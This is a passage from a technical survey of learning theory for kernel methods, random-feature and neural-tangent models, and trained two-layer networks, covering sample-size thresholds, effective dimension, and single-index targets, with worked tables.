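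For λ > 0 and under technical conditions, Defilippis and colleagues prove that the relative error of their formula is typically of order n^(−1/2) + N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires sums of squares and products of the eigenfunctions to stay close to their means, with exponentially small probabilities of large deviations. Vectors with independent Gaussian entries satisfy this assumption, but polynomials of degree 2 and higher on the sphere do not, because their squares deviate too often. Defilippis and colleagues leave relaxing the assumption to future work, and expect to be able to do so with a method from *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024), which contains the corresponding results for infinite width. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) still relies on a similar assumption. For the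 sphere, then, the formula is a well-supported approximation that has been proved only in the limits that other authors have treated.

### The NT model at finite width

The features of the NT model are harder to analyse because each neuron contributes d of them, and these are not independent. In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2022) proved two results for the case in which the number of parameters Nd exceeds n by at least a power of log(Nd).

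The model can then fit any labels whatsoever, including pure noise, and its kernel matrix has no eigenvalue close to zero. For the ReLU and n between d and d², the smallest eigenvalue is about 1/4, which is the NT kernel's weight above degree 1. Moreover, the test error at finite width differs from that of the infinite-width kernel by at most

(‖f*‖₂² + τ²) · √(n/(Nd)),

up to logarithmic factors, for every λ ≥ 0. Once Nd is much larger than n, further width neither helps nor hurts. The proof shows that the finite-width kernel matrix agrees with the infinite-width one in every direction up to a small relative error. Agreement on average would not be enough, because ridge regression inverts the matrix, and a direction with a small eigenvalue can have a large effect on the prediction.

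For n ≪ d², the NT model should therefore match linear ridge regression with the penalty c given by the formulas above at ℓ = 1, which is 4λ + 1 for the ReLU. Montanari and Zhong tested this with a noisy linear target, 500 dimensions and 4,000 samples, and found that the errors of the two models matched closely as N varied from 10 to 1,000.

The theorem does not cover the case Nd ≪ n, or cases where n is proportional to d² or a higher integer power of d. In the first case, the approximation error from Ghorbani and colleagues is still a lower bound, but no matching upper bound is available at finite n. Simulations suggest behavior similar to that of the RF model. With 20 dimensions and λ → 0, the error was large wherever Nd was close to n and fell quickly on either side, almost symmetrically in Nd and n.

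The eigenvalues near that peak are now known in one case. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, let N grow in proportion to d and n in proportion to Nd, so that n is of order d². They found that the kernel's eigenvalues are distributed like those of a matrix built from n independent feature vectors with a certain covariance. The quadratic and higher Hermite parts of σ′ act as independent noise, as the high-degree parts of the activation do in the RF model. Their theorem requires σ′ to be continuous, which rules out the ReLU. It also doesn't give the test error, which depends on the eigenvectors too, and no formula for the NT model's test error at this scaling seems to exist yet.

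### Three combinations at d = 100

The table applies these results to a noiseless ReLU neuron, fitted with plain ReLU features and λ → 0. The target's mean square at each degree is then proportional to the kernel's weight at that degree, so the RF formulas for N < n and N > n both become R = A/(1 − r), where r is again the smaller of n and N divided by the larger. The last column comes from the formula of Defilippis and colleagues, with the large-d weights of the ReLU. For the NT model, that column shows the infinite-width error.

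| Samples n | Neurons N | Model | Parameters p | Scarcer resource | Degree learned | Limiting error | Error at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | RF | 100,000 | samples | 1 | 26.7% | 25.8% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | NT | 10 million | samples | 1 | 26.7% | 26.2% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | RF | 2,000 | features | 1 | 26.7% | 22.6% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | NT | 200,000 | samples | 2 | 3.3% | 4.7% |
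| 20,000 | 20,000 | RF | 20,000 | neither | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | NT | 2 million | samples | 2 | 3.3% | 4.7% |

With 1,000 samples, the two models perform nearly the same, and 100,000 neurons are far more than either can use. With 20,000 samples and 2,000 neurons, only the NT model has enough parameters to fit quadratic functions. The RF model's error is still below its limiting value, because its 2,000 features are 40% as many as the 5,049 quadratic coefficients and already capture part of them.

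The RF model's error peaks at a width of 20,000. The model needs about 200,000 neurons to reach an error of 4.9%, close to the NT model's infinite-width value. Whether an NT model with 2,000 neurons reaches 4.7% is less certain. That model has ten times as many parameters as there are samples, so √(n/(Nd)) is about 0.32. At this size, Montanari and Zhong's bound is too loose to show whether the model reaches 4.7%, even without the bound's logarithmic factors.

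## Theorems for structured inputs: when the effective dimension is smaller

The thresholds so far are powers of d because the theorems assume the inputs are spread evenly over all d directions. Real inputs rarely are. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a few smooth patterns account for most of the variance, and the label often depends on those patterns. A kernel might then need far fewer than d^ℓ samples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ.

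### Signal and noise coordinates

In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2021), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues studied inputs whose coordinates, after a suitable rotation, fall into two groups. The d₀ signal coordinates have variance r² each, with r > 1, and the other d − d₀ coordinates have variance 1. Each group is uniformly distributed on its own sphere. The target depends only on the signal coordinates, so the others are noise, but the learner doesn't know the rotation. Both d₀ and r² grow like powers of d.

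The effective dimension of such inputs is

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

The second quantity, d/r², is roughly the number of extra signal coordinates whose combined variance would equal that of all the noise coordinates. All the thresholds use d_eff in place of d. If n is well above d_eff^ℓ and well below d_eff^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression learns the target only up to degree ℓ. With unlimited data and N in the same range, the RF model fits the target up to degree ℓ and the NT model up to degree ℓ + 1.

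The kernel's eigenvalues explain the replacement. A rotation-invariant kernel divides its linear weight a₁ among the directions in proportion to their variance. The total variance is d₀r² + d − d₀, so the eigenvalue of one signal direction is

a₁r²/(d₀r² + d − d₀) = a₁/(d₀ + (d − d₀)/r²).

The last denominator lies between d_eff and 2d_eff. At degree k it is raised to the k-th power, so the eigenvalues are of order k!·aₖ/d_eff^k, and the kernel needs about d_eff^k samples to overcome its self-induced penalty.

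### A cubic target with weak and strong structure

This example uses the dimensions from Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations, d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, with n set to d^1.5 = 32,768 samples. The target is again the cubic u³ − 3u, but u is now one signal coordinate divided by r.

| Variance ratio r² | d_eff | log n / log d_eff | Highest degree learned | Cubic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.5 | 1 | not learned |
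| 4 | 256 | 1.9 | 1 | not learned |
| 16 | 64 | 2.5 | 2 | not learned |
| 64 | 16 | 3.75 | 3 | learned |

The change comes at r² = 32, where d_eff³ equals n. Raising r² beyond 64 brings no further reduction, because d_eff can't fall below d₀. In the limit, the kernel then does as well as it would with the irrelevant coordinates removed beforehand. The dimensions here are small for a limit theorem, but the coefficient counts are consistent with it. There are 800 independent cubic functions on a sphere in 16 dimensions and 179 million in 1,024 dimensions.

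With this structure, RF and NT models with equal numbers of parameters also no longer perform equally well. At d_eff = 16, the RF model needs about 16³ = 4,096 neurons, and the same number of parameters, to learn a cubic target. The NT model needs only about 16² = 256 neurons, but each has 1,024 trained coefficients, for a total of 262,144 parameters. Most of those coefficients multiply irrelevant coordinates, so Ghorbani and colleagues count N·d_eff effective parameters for the NT model instead of Nd.

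### Why a trained network depends less on the variance ratio

A network that trains its first layer can have weight vectors that lie within the signal directions, so no neuron depends on the irrelevant coordinates. The length of these vectors can also compensate for r. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that if N lies well between d₀^ℓ and d₀^(ℓ+1), the error of the best network with N neurons does not depend on r and is at most about the mean square of the target's part above degree ℓ + 1.

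Their proof places an NT model inside the network. Two neurons with nearly equal first-layer weights w and w + εa, and with output weights −1/ε and 1/ε, together compute

[σ(⟨w + εa, x⟩) − σ(⟨w, x⟩)]/ε ≈ ⟨a, x⟩ σ′(⟨w, x⟩),

which is one neuron of an NT model. A network can therefore imitate an NT model with half as many neurons and with any choice of w, including vectors w in the signal directions. In the example above, a few times 256 neurons are enough for a cubic target at every r², whereas the NT model with random weights needs more than a million neurons when r² = 1.

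This theorem establishes an advantage in what networks can represent with the best possible weights. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds those weights from a limited sample.

### When the variance falls off gradually

Two groups of coordinates are a crude description of most data. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, considered Gaussian inputs in which the j-th direction has variance σⱼ proportional to j^(−α). They use two definitions of effective dimension:

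r₀ = (Σⱼ σⱼ)/σ₁ and R₀ = (Σⱼ σⱼ)²/Σⱼ σⱼ².

Both r₀ and R₀ equal d when all variances are equal. For d = 100 and α = 1/2, r₀ is 18.6 and R₀ is 66.6. How soon a kernel learns functions of the strongest direction depends on r₀, which for two groups of coordinates equals the denominator d₀ + (d − d₀)/r² above. The typical cosine between two random inputs is about 1/√R₀, so they are closer to orthogonal when R₀ is larger.

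Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, derived the limiting eigenvalues for α < 1 and kernels of finite degree. If the variances sum to 1, a product of Hermite polynomials with degree βⱼ in the j-th direction and total degree k belongs to the eigenvalue

k!·aₖ·σ₁^β₁ · σ₂^β₂ ⋯ σ_d^β_d.

For the single ReLU neuron, with its argument scaled to variance 1, the kernel begins to learn the degree-k part when n is near 1/(k!·σᵏ), where σ is the share of the total variance along the direction of w*. For d = 100 and α = 1/2, this gives the following rough sample sizes.

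| Direction of w* | Quadratic part | Degree-4 part |
|---|---|---|
| strongest | 170 | 5,000 |
| any, if all variances are equal | 5,000 | 4.2 million |
| weakest | 17,000 | 50 million |

Unequal variances thus help with some targets and hurt with others. In the limit, the degree-k part needs about d^(k(1−α)) samples when w* is the strongest direction, and about dᵏ when it is the weakest or a random one. A random direction doesn't lower the exponent of d because it draws on too many weak directions. These single-neuron results assume that Hermite polynomials can replace the kernel's true eigenfunctions when one computes the error, a conjecture for which Rizzi and colleagues give numerical evidence.

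The effect of label noise on the test error still peaks when n is near a whole power of d, whatever the target, because that is where the model fits most of the directions at the next degree. On a sphere, the drop in error from learning a degree coincides with this peak. With unequal variances and a well-aligned target, the drop comes earlier, so the later peak adds error with no drop to offset it. The peaks become lower as α approaches 1.

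For α > 1, the effective dimension r₀ stays bounded as d grows (at α = 2 it tends to 1.64). Wortsman and Loureiro found that the kernel's eigenvalues then decay smoothly with the same exponent α as the variances. For targets concentrated on the strong directions, the error falls as a power of n, as in the classical theory, instead of in steps. Interpolation behaves worse here, because at λ = 0 label noise contributes an error that does not vanish as n grows. With a fixed positive λ, this contribution falls like n^(−(1−1/α)), up to logarithmic factors.

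### Kernels with built-in locality

Every result in this section so far relies on structure in the inputs, since the kernel itself treats all directions alike. A designer can also build knowledge of the problem into the kernel. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, analysed the NT kernel of a network with one convolutional layer. The input is a ring of d pixels with independent random values ±1, and the kernel compares two images patch by patch:

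K(x, x′) = (1/d) Σₖ h(⟨x₍ₖ₎, x′₍ₖ₎⟩/q),

where x₍ₖ₎ contains the q neighbouring pixels that start at pixel k.

The eigenfunctions are products of distinct pixels, such as x₁x₂x₄, and the eigenvalue of a product is proportional to the number of patches that contain all its pixels. With q = 10, nine patches contain both x₁ and x₂, one contains both x₁ and x₁₀, and none contains both x₁ and x₅₀, so x₁x₅₀ has eigenvalue zero. Restricting the kernel to local products leaves d·C(q − 1, k − 1) directions at degree k. Global pooling, which sums over all pairs of patches from the two images, leaves only functions that stay the same when the image shifts along the ring, and there are C(q − 1, k − 1) of these at degree k.

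| Degree k | All products, d = 100 | Local kernel, q = 10 | Local kernel with global pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 900 | 9 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 3,600 | 36 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 8,400 | 84 |

The authors checked the spectral conditions of Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari and showed that the required sample sizes follow these counts. For a local, shift-invariant polynomial of degree ℓ, an ordinary inner-product kernel needs about d^ℓ samples, the local kernel d·q^(ℓ−1), and the local kernel with pooling q^(ℓ−1). Pooling without locality, with patches as large as the image, needs d^(ℓ−1). Pooling therefore saves a factor of d at every degree, and locality saves a factor of (d/q)^(ℓ−1).

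Restricting a kernel to local patches also limits what it can learn, however much data it gets. Suppose the target is a ReLU neuron with equal weights on all 100 pixels. Only 900 of the 4,950 pixel pairs in its quadratic part fit into a patch of ten, so the local kernel cannot learn the other 82% of that part. Its error stays above about 22% of the variance for every n, whereas an ordinary kernel's error falls to 3.3% once n is well above d². Pooling has a corresponding limit, which Misiakiewicz and Mei demonstrated in a simulation with 30 pixels. The pooled kernels learned the sum of all products xᵢxᵢ₊₁xᵢ₊₂ from fewer samples than their unpooled counterparts, but when the terms had alternating signs, the pooled kernels did no better than predicting zero.

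### Inputs without a convenient distribution

How far do the floors extend when the inputs follow neither a sphere nor a simple Gaussian model? Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Overparameterized Random Feature Regression with Nearly Orthogonal Data*, assume no distribution at all. Their inputs are fixed vectors of length 1, and the condition is that

Σ ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩^(2(ℓ+1)), summed over all pairs i ≠ j,

goes to zero as n grows. Anyone can compute this sum for a given dataset. If N is also much larger than n, RF regression is close to regression with a polynomial kernel of degree ℓ plus the familiar extra ridge penalty. For new inputs that are nearly orthogonal to the training data in the same sense, and for a single neuron with a random direction as the target, they prove that the test error is at least about ‖P>ℓ f*‖₂².

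This generality makes the condition less precise. For 1,000 random points on the sphere at d = 100, the sum is about 290 at ℓ = 1 and drops below 1 only at ℓ = 3. The condition would therefore allow a cubic fit, although the sharp theorem for the sphere limits the fit to degree 1. The condition is loose because it adds up the squares of all matrix entries, which ignores cancellations between them.

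Sharper results require stronger assumptions about the inputs. Suppose n grows like the q-th power of the effective dimension (q no longer denotes a patch size). One would expect kernels to learn polynomials up to degree ⌊q⌋ regardless of the details of the input distribution, a property known as universality. According to the survey of earlier work in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, the corresponding approximation of the kernel matrix holds at q = 1 for a wide class of distributions with bounded fourth moments, and at q = 2 for inputs whose first eight moments match those of a Gaussian. For general q, mild moment conditions gave only the weaker bound of ⌊2q⌋ on the degree. The paper lowers this bound to ⌊4q/3⌋ for Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, and proves a matching lower bound on the test error for targets that depend on a few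 directions. At q = 1.5, the expected maximum degree is 1, while the older bound allows degree 3 and the new one allows degree 2.

The remaining gap comes partly from the proof method. Expanding the kernel in Hermite polynomials of the inner product cannot give a better cut than ⌊4q/3⌋, even when all variances are equal. In that case, separating each input's length from its direction gives ⌊q⌋. The paper leaves the question open for unequal variances. Rizzi and colleagues have since proved an exact error formula for power-law variances, but only for kernels and targets of finite degree.

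### The position of the target among the eigenfunctions

To compare these cases, list the kernel's eigenfunctions for the actual input distribution in order of decreasing eigenvalue, and let βⱼ be the target's coefficient on the j-th. A common approximation for a small λ and clean labels, which *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also uses, is that n samples teach the kernel the first n eigenfunctions:

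R ≈ Σⱼ βⱼ², summed over j > n.

Proofs of this rule exist only for special cases, such as data on a regular lattice, and the rule can underestimate the error. For the ReLU neuron with 1,000 samples on the sphere at d = 100, it gives an error of about 22% of the variance, while the more exact formula gives 25.5%.

Finding the eigenfunctions is usually the hard part. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, propose approximating them with products of Hermite polynomials along the principal directions of the data, with eigenvalues that depend only on the data covariance and the kernel. They prove that this approximation becomes exact for Gaussian inputs in the limits of a very wide Gaussian kernel and of an inner-product kernel whose coefficients fall off very fast. The approximation is inaccurate when the kernel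 is too narrow or the data are far from Gaussian, and for the ReLU NTK also when the effective dimension is low.

The outcome in each case depends on how much of the target lies in the leading eigenfunctions. In the example with 1,024 dimensions and 32,768 samples, suppose the kernel has equal coefficients a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. If r² = 64, the cubic functions of the signal coordinates are among the first 2,000 eigenfunctions, and the kernel learns the target. If all variances are equal, about 526,000 functions of lower degree come before the first cubic one.

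## Proofs that trained networks learn what fixed features miss

A network may be able to represent a function that training never finds. A proof that training outperforms fixed features must therefore show that the RF and NT models cannot fully learn some target and that gradient descent, started from random weights, learns it. Such proofs exist for quadratic functions and single-index targets. Related theorems identify targets that are also hard for gradient descent.

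### Quadratic targets

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, studied targets f*(x) = ⟨x, Bx⟩ + b₀, where B is a symmetric d × d matrix and the constant b₀ gives the target mean zero. The inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the activation is quadratic and the data are unlimited. As d goes to infinity, the number of neurons grows as N = ρd, with ρ fixed.

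The errors of the two fixed-feature models depend on B only through

q = Tr(B)²/(d·‖B‖²),

where Tr(B) is the sum of the eigenvalues and ‖B‖² the sum of their squares. This number lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the target's variance that comes from the length of the input, because replacing every eigenvalue by the average one turns ⟨x, Bx⟩ into a multiple of ‖x‖². (On the sphere all inputs have the same length, and this part of the target would be a constant.) As shares of the target's variance, the errors are:

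- RF: 1 − q·ρ/(1 + ρ)
- NT: (1 − ρ)²(1 − q) + (1 − ρ)q if ρ < 1, and zero otherwise
- trained network: the sum of the squares of all eigenvalues except the N largest, divided by ‖B‖²

The result for the trained network requires B to have no negative eigenvalues, because the network's output weights are fixed at 1, so it can only add squares.

Suppose half the eigenvalues of B are 1 and half are 0. Then Tr(B) and ‖B‖² both equal d/2, so q = 1/2. With d/2 neurons, the RF error is 1 − (1/2)(1/3) = 5/6, and the NT error is (1/4)(1/2) + (1/2)(1/2) = 3/8. The trained network has one neuron for each nonzero eigenvalue, so its error is zero.

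| N/d | RF | NT | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, N is much larger than d but still proportional to it. The RF model needs on the order of d² neurons to learn the rest of the target function. The NT model and the trained network both train Nd weights, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference between them.

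### Random directions and leading directions

Every quadratic function corresponds to a symmetric matrix. The target's matrix is B, and the matrix of a random feature ⟨w, x⟩² is wwᵀ. The RF model combines N = ρd of these features, far too few to match the roughly d²/2 free entries of B. But the matrices wwᵀ average to a multiple of the identity, so their sum approximates the part of the target that depends only on the length of x. Because the average over ρd neurons is imperfect, the model captures a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of that part. If the trace of B is zero, as for x₁² − x₂², the RF model captures nothing.

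The NT model computes Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ, x⟩⟨wᵢ, x⟩ with trainable vectors aᵢ. In a basis whose first N vectors span the random weights, the model can match every entry of B in the first N rows or the first N columns. It can't match the remaining square block, which contains a fraction (1 − ρ)² of the entries. The identity part of B, however, lies entirely on the diagonal, and the block contains a fraction 1 − ρ of the diagonal. These two fractions give the two terms of the NT error.

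The trained network computes ⟨x, WWᵀx⟩ plus a constant, where the columns of W are the first-layer weight vectors, and its error is 2‖B − WWᵀ‖² once the constant is right. By a classical theorem of Eckart and Young, the best W keeps the N leading eigenvectors of B. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent reaches this optimum. At every stationary point that isn't a global minimum, the loss curves downward in some direction, so training from a random start almost never ends there. Their theorem applies in the limit where the step size goes to zero first and the training time then goes to infinity. Since gradient descent uses each sample only once, this limit requires unlimited data, and the theorem gives no sample size.

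Random features have lower error when their directions suit the target. If the random weights have a covariance proportional to B, the RF error in the example becomes 1/(1 + 2ρ). At N = d/2 the error is 0.5 instead of 0.83, and it goes to zero as ρ grows. In practice nobody knows B beforehand, and training the first layer is a way to find its leading directions.

The trained network has zero error in the table partly because of the convenient choice of B. In simulations with d = 450, Ghorbani and colleagues drew the eigenvalues from an exponential distribution. For this distribution q is again 1/2, so the limits for RF and NT are the same as in the table, but a trained network with d/2 neurons captures only the larger half of the eigenvalues, which leaves an error of 3.3%. The simulated errors of all three models were close to the predictions.

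For quadratic targets, the trained network's advantage over the NT model disappears once the number of neurons N reaches the input dimension d. The paper conjectures that the advantage persists at larger widths for polynomials of degree 3 and above, which the NT model cannot learn with any number of neurons proportional to d.

They found the same ranking in a classification problem, where the labels +1 and −1 mark two Gaussian clouds with the same centre and slightly different covariances, I − Δ and I + Δ. If half the eigenvalues of Δ are 2/√d and the others are zero, their theorems give errors at N = d/2 of 0.86 for RF, 0.62 for NT and 0.50 for the best network. The paper's summary formula for the RF error has 1 + 2ρ where the theorem implies 1 + ρ. They did not prove that gradient descent finds the best network for this problem.

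### One neuron or very many

The running example, a target that is itself a single neuron, allows a sharper comparison. Montanari sets two theorems about it side by side.

In the first, the model is also a single neuron, σ(⟨w, x⟩), and gradient descent with very small steps trains w. If σ is smooth and strictly increasing and n is at least a constant times d log d, the weights converge exponentially fast, and the test error exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times d·log n/n. The ReLU does not satisfy these conditions, but other proofs cover it.

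In the second theorem, the model has a very large number of neurons and a factor 1/√N in front of their sum. Training again drives the training error to zero, but the network now stays close to its NT model, so the lower bound on test error from the staircase theorems applies to it too. Although the large network contains the small one as a special case, it predicts worse, which Montanari presents as an apparent paradox.

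A single neuron learns w* and the wide network doesn't because the two models differ in both width and output scale. The single neuron starts out almost perpendicular to w* and can fit the labels only by rotating all the way to it. In the wide network, if all N neurons change by a small amount δ in a coordinated way, the output changes by up to N·δ/√N = √N·δ, so a change of order 1/√N per neuron is enough to fit the labels. Training stops once the labels fit, when every neuron still points almost exactly where it started, so none has aligned with w*.

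With a factor of 1/N in front of the sum, the same coordinated change moves the output by only δ, so each neuron must move a distance that does not shrink as N grows. Chizat and colleagues found this dependence on scaling for lazy training.

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues compare two output scales in a simulation with 512 dimensions, 5,120 neurons and a target made of two ReLU neurons. Under the smaller scale, the neurons move away from their starting points and align with the two target directions. Under the larger scale, they hardly move, although both networks reach a training error below 0.001.

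Montanari's second theorem requires a width N above a constant times n²/d and d log d. An explicit bound earlier in the same slides, on the gap between a network and its NT model, becomes small only for N above n⁵/d⁴. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, these widths are 10,000 and 10 million neurons, ignoring constants. The exact width at which the floor applies is therefore uncertain, but some finite width is enough under this scaling.

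In their paper on linearised networks, Ghorbani and colleagues stress that in the single-neuron case, one neuron can represent the target exactly and gradient descent on that neuron finds it. The gap is therefore between linearised networks and networks as people train them, not just between the two function classes.

### An exponential lower bound for the same target

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, reached a much more drastic conclusion about a single ReLU neuron. The target is max(⟨w*, x⟩ + b*, 0) with Gaussian inputs, and the model is Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ(x) with r random features. For a suitable bias b*, they proved that a mean-square error of at most 1/50 requires, with high probability,

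r · maxᵢ|uᵢ| ≥ exp(c·d)/(200d⁴),

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must be exponential in d. By contrast, the theorems for a fixed target on the sphere say that about d² random features already bring the error down to 3.3% of the variance.

The results differ because their targets differ. Yehudai and Shamir give w* a length of d³ in the theorems (their introduction says d²), whereas its length is 1 in the running example. With a bias near zero, the d³ neuron's output has a mean square of about d⁶/2, so an error of 1/50 is only 1/(25d⁶) of that, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ at d = 100. The share of a ReLU neuron's variance above degree ℓ falls only like ℓ^(−3/2), so a polynomial would need a degree of order d⁴ to be this accurate, and the number of coefficients at such degrees is exponential in d. Both results are consistent with the number of features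 needed for a fixed relative accuracy growing as a power of d, where the power rises as the tolerated error falls.

The proof uses a triangular wave ψ, which is a sum of about 6d² ReLUs. If w has length d and a random direction, ψ(⟨w, x⟩) oscillates so fast that its squared correlation with any fixed function is exponentially small on average. A weighted sum of random features with moderate coefficients is then nearly uncorrelated with the wave, so the features must fail to approximate at least one of the ReLUs that make it up. For features that depend on the input only through random directions, rotational symmetry extends the failure to every w* of the given length. A second theorem covers features of any kind, including NT features and kernels centred on training points, but guarantees only that some hard w* exists.

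Ghorbani and colleagues describe w* in this work as chosen by an adversary who has seen the features, but in the current version of the theorems w* is fixed before the features are drawn. The bound allows a model with few features if its coefficients are exponentially large, a case the staircase theorems rule out. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the restriction on the coefficients is unnecessary.

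### One gradient step

Ba and colleagues examine whether a single gradient step on the first layer, the least possible amount of training, is enough to get below the floor. They use a single-index target with a nonzero linear part, Gaussian inputs, and n, d and N in fixed proportion. After the step, they fit the output weights by ridge regression on a fresh sample of size n. Without the step, the RF model, the NT model and all rotation-invariant kernels of the usual kind would learn only the linear part of the target in this regime.

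The gradient has a simple form. Up to a small relative error, the step moves neuron i by

η · μ₁ · aᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ,

where η is the step size, μ₁ the activation's first Hermite coefficient and aᵢ the neuron's output weight. All neurons move along the same line. Its direction is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, which for Gaussian inputs is an estimate of w* times the size of the target's linear part.

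Because the output weights are of order 1/√N, a step size η that stays constant as N grows moves each neuron by only order 1/√N, which is small compared with its length of about 1. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues proved that the new features still behave like linear functions of the input plus independent noise. Such a step lowers the RF model's test error at every n/d and N/d, but the error stays above the linear-only floor, and the improvement fades as N/d grows.

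A step size of order √N moves each neuron by a distance comparable to its own length. All neurons now share a sizeable component along w*, and their nonlinear parts are no longer nearly independent. Averaging over many neurons that moved by a similar amount cancels their random components. What remains is a smoothed activation applied to the right direction,

E_ξ[σ(κ⟨w*, x⟩ + ξ)],

where ξ is a standard Gaussian variable and κ measures how far these neurons moved. Let τ* be the mean-square error of this function as an approximation to the target, at the best κ. For bounded activations and n/d above some constant, the test error after the step is at most 10τ* plus terms that vanish as n/d grows.

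Whether the error drops below the floor depends on how well the smoothed activation fits the target. If the activation and the target function are both erf, the fit is perfect at κ = √3, and the error falls like d/n. A kernel's error would remain at 8.6% of the variance, the share from erf's components above degree 1. If both are tanh, the error also drops below the floor. For pairs with a large τ*, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the authors expect that learning good features takes more than one step.

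Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, asked the same question about networks with many layers and no nonlinearity. Such a network can only compute linear functions, so it has no floor to break, but its features still change during training. At infinite width, one step adds a single term to the kernel of each layer,

K + (η²·d_ℓ/n²) · K y yᵀ K, with d_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ²,

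where K is the kernel matrix of the inputs and ℓ the number of the layer. The change is larger in deeper layers. Its effect on kernel ridge regression is to multiply the whole prediction by a constant of at least 1, which undoes part of the shrinkage from the ridge penalty and amplifies noise along with the signal.

With equal variance in all input directions, no step size makes this better than ordinary ridge regression with a well-chosen λ. An advantage appears if one direction has a much larger variance and the target depends on it strongly enough. For n/d = 0.2, noise variance 1 and a direction with 11 times the usual variance, their theorem guarantees an advantage when the target's squared coefficient along that direction is between 0.13 and 0.48. This is consistent with the benefit that Ba and colleagues found for equal variances and small steps, because that result applies to networks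 of limited width.

### Targets that are hard for gradient descent

The first gradient step finds w* through the linear part of the target. For He₃(⟨w*, x⟩) the linear part is zero, so the label-weighted average of the inputs contains only noise. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) worked out how many samples stochastic gradient descent needs in such cases to estimate one unknown direction when it uses each sample once. In their setting, the expected loss depends only on the correlation m between the current direction w and w*, and the information exponent k is the order of the first nonzero derivative of this loss at m = 0.

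For a neuron whose activation matches the target function g, the expected squared loss is a constant minus 2 Σⱼ μⱼ²mʲ/j!. The information exponent k is then the lowest degree j ≥ 1 at which g's Hermite coefficient μⱼ is nonzero. For the ReLU, k = 1. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the algorithm needs on the order of d samples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, up to further logarithmic factors, and that it fails with substantially fewer.

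The sample count for k ≥ 3 comes from comparing signal with noise. At a random start, the correlation m between w and w* is about 1/√d. With M samples and a step size of δ/d, noise moves the correlation by about δ√M/d. This must not exceed 1/√d, so δ can be at most √(d/M). The signal in each step is of order m^(k−1), so over M steps it moves the correlation by about Mδm^(k−1)/d. For w to leave the starting region, this movement must be at least as large as m. Substituting m = 1/√d and δ = √(d/M) gives M ≥ d^(k−1). Once the correlation is substantial, learning w* takes only order d more samples, so for k ≥ 2 nearly all the data are used to leave the starting region.

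The table compares this algorithm with a rotation-invariant kernel, which has to fit terms up to the target's highest degree. The table omits logarithmic factors other than those shown.

| Target as a function of ⟨w*, x⟩ | Information exponent | Samples for one trained neuron | Samples for a kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| He₁ + He₃ | 1 | d | d³ |
| He₂ | 2 | d log d | d² |
| He₃ | 3 | d² | d³ |
| He₄ | 4 | d³ | d⁴ |

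Training helps most when a target has a low-degree part that reveals the direction and high-degree parts that are easy to learn once the direction is known. For a pure polynomial of degree 3 or more, the gain is only a factor of d. The neuron in this comparison is also given the correct activation, which a user would not normally know.

The exponent measures the difficulty for one particular algorithm, and a small change can lower it. Suppose someone squares the labels of the target He₃ before training. The square is

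He₃² = He₆ + 9He₄ + 18He₂ + 6,

whose first nonzero coefficient above the constant is at degree 2. The search for w* then has an information exponent of 2 and needs about d log d samples instead of d². Using a sample twice can have a similar effect without any explicit squaring. The first step changes the neuron's output on that sample in proportion to the label, so the second gradient contains the square of the label. Later revisions of the exponent take such transformations into account. The count d^(k−1) is therefore no limit on gradient-based training in general.

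Less is known about multi-index targets, which depend on several unknown directions. If the number of directions stays fixed and the target is smooth, bounded and not a polynomial, Ghorbani and colleagues note that RF and NT models keep a positive error, while a network with a constant number of neurons can approximate the target as closely as desired. They knew of no general theorem showing that gradient descent finds this network, and expected one to hold only for certain targets. The product x₁x₂x₃, for example, is difficult because its correlation with a neuron of direction w is proportional to w₁w₂w₃, which is of order d^(−3/2) at a random start, as weak a signal as He₃ provides. According to Bhandarkar and Hanin's survey of related work, multi-index targets require characteristic batch sizes and numbers of gradient steps. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, there are also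 classes of functions for which no algorithm can construct a good network approximation in polynomial time, even when given the input distribution.

### Learning a direction from examples in a prompt

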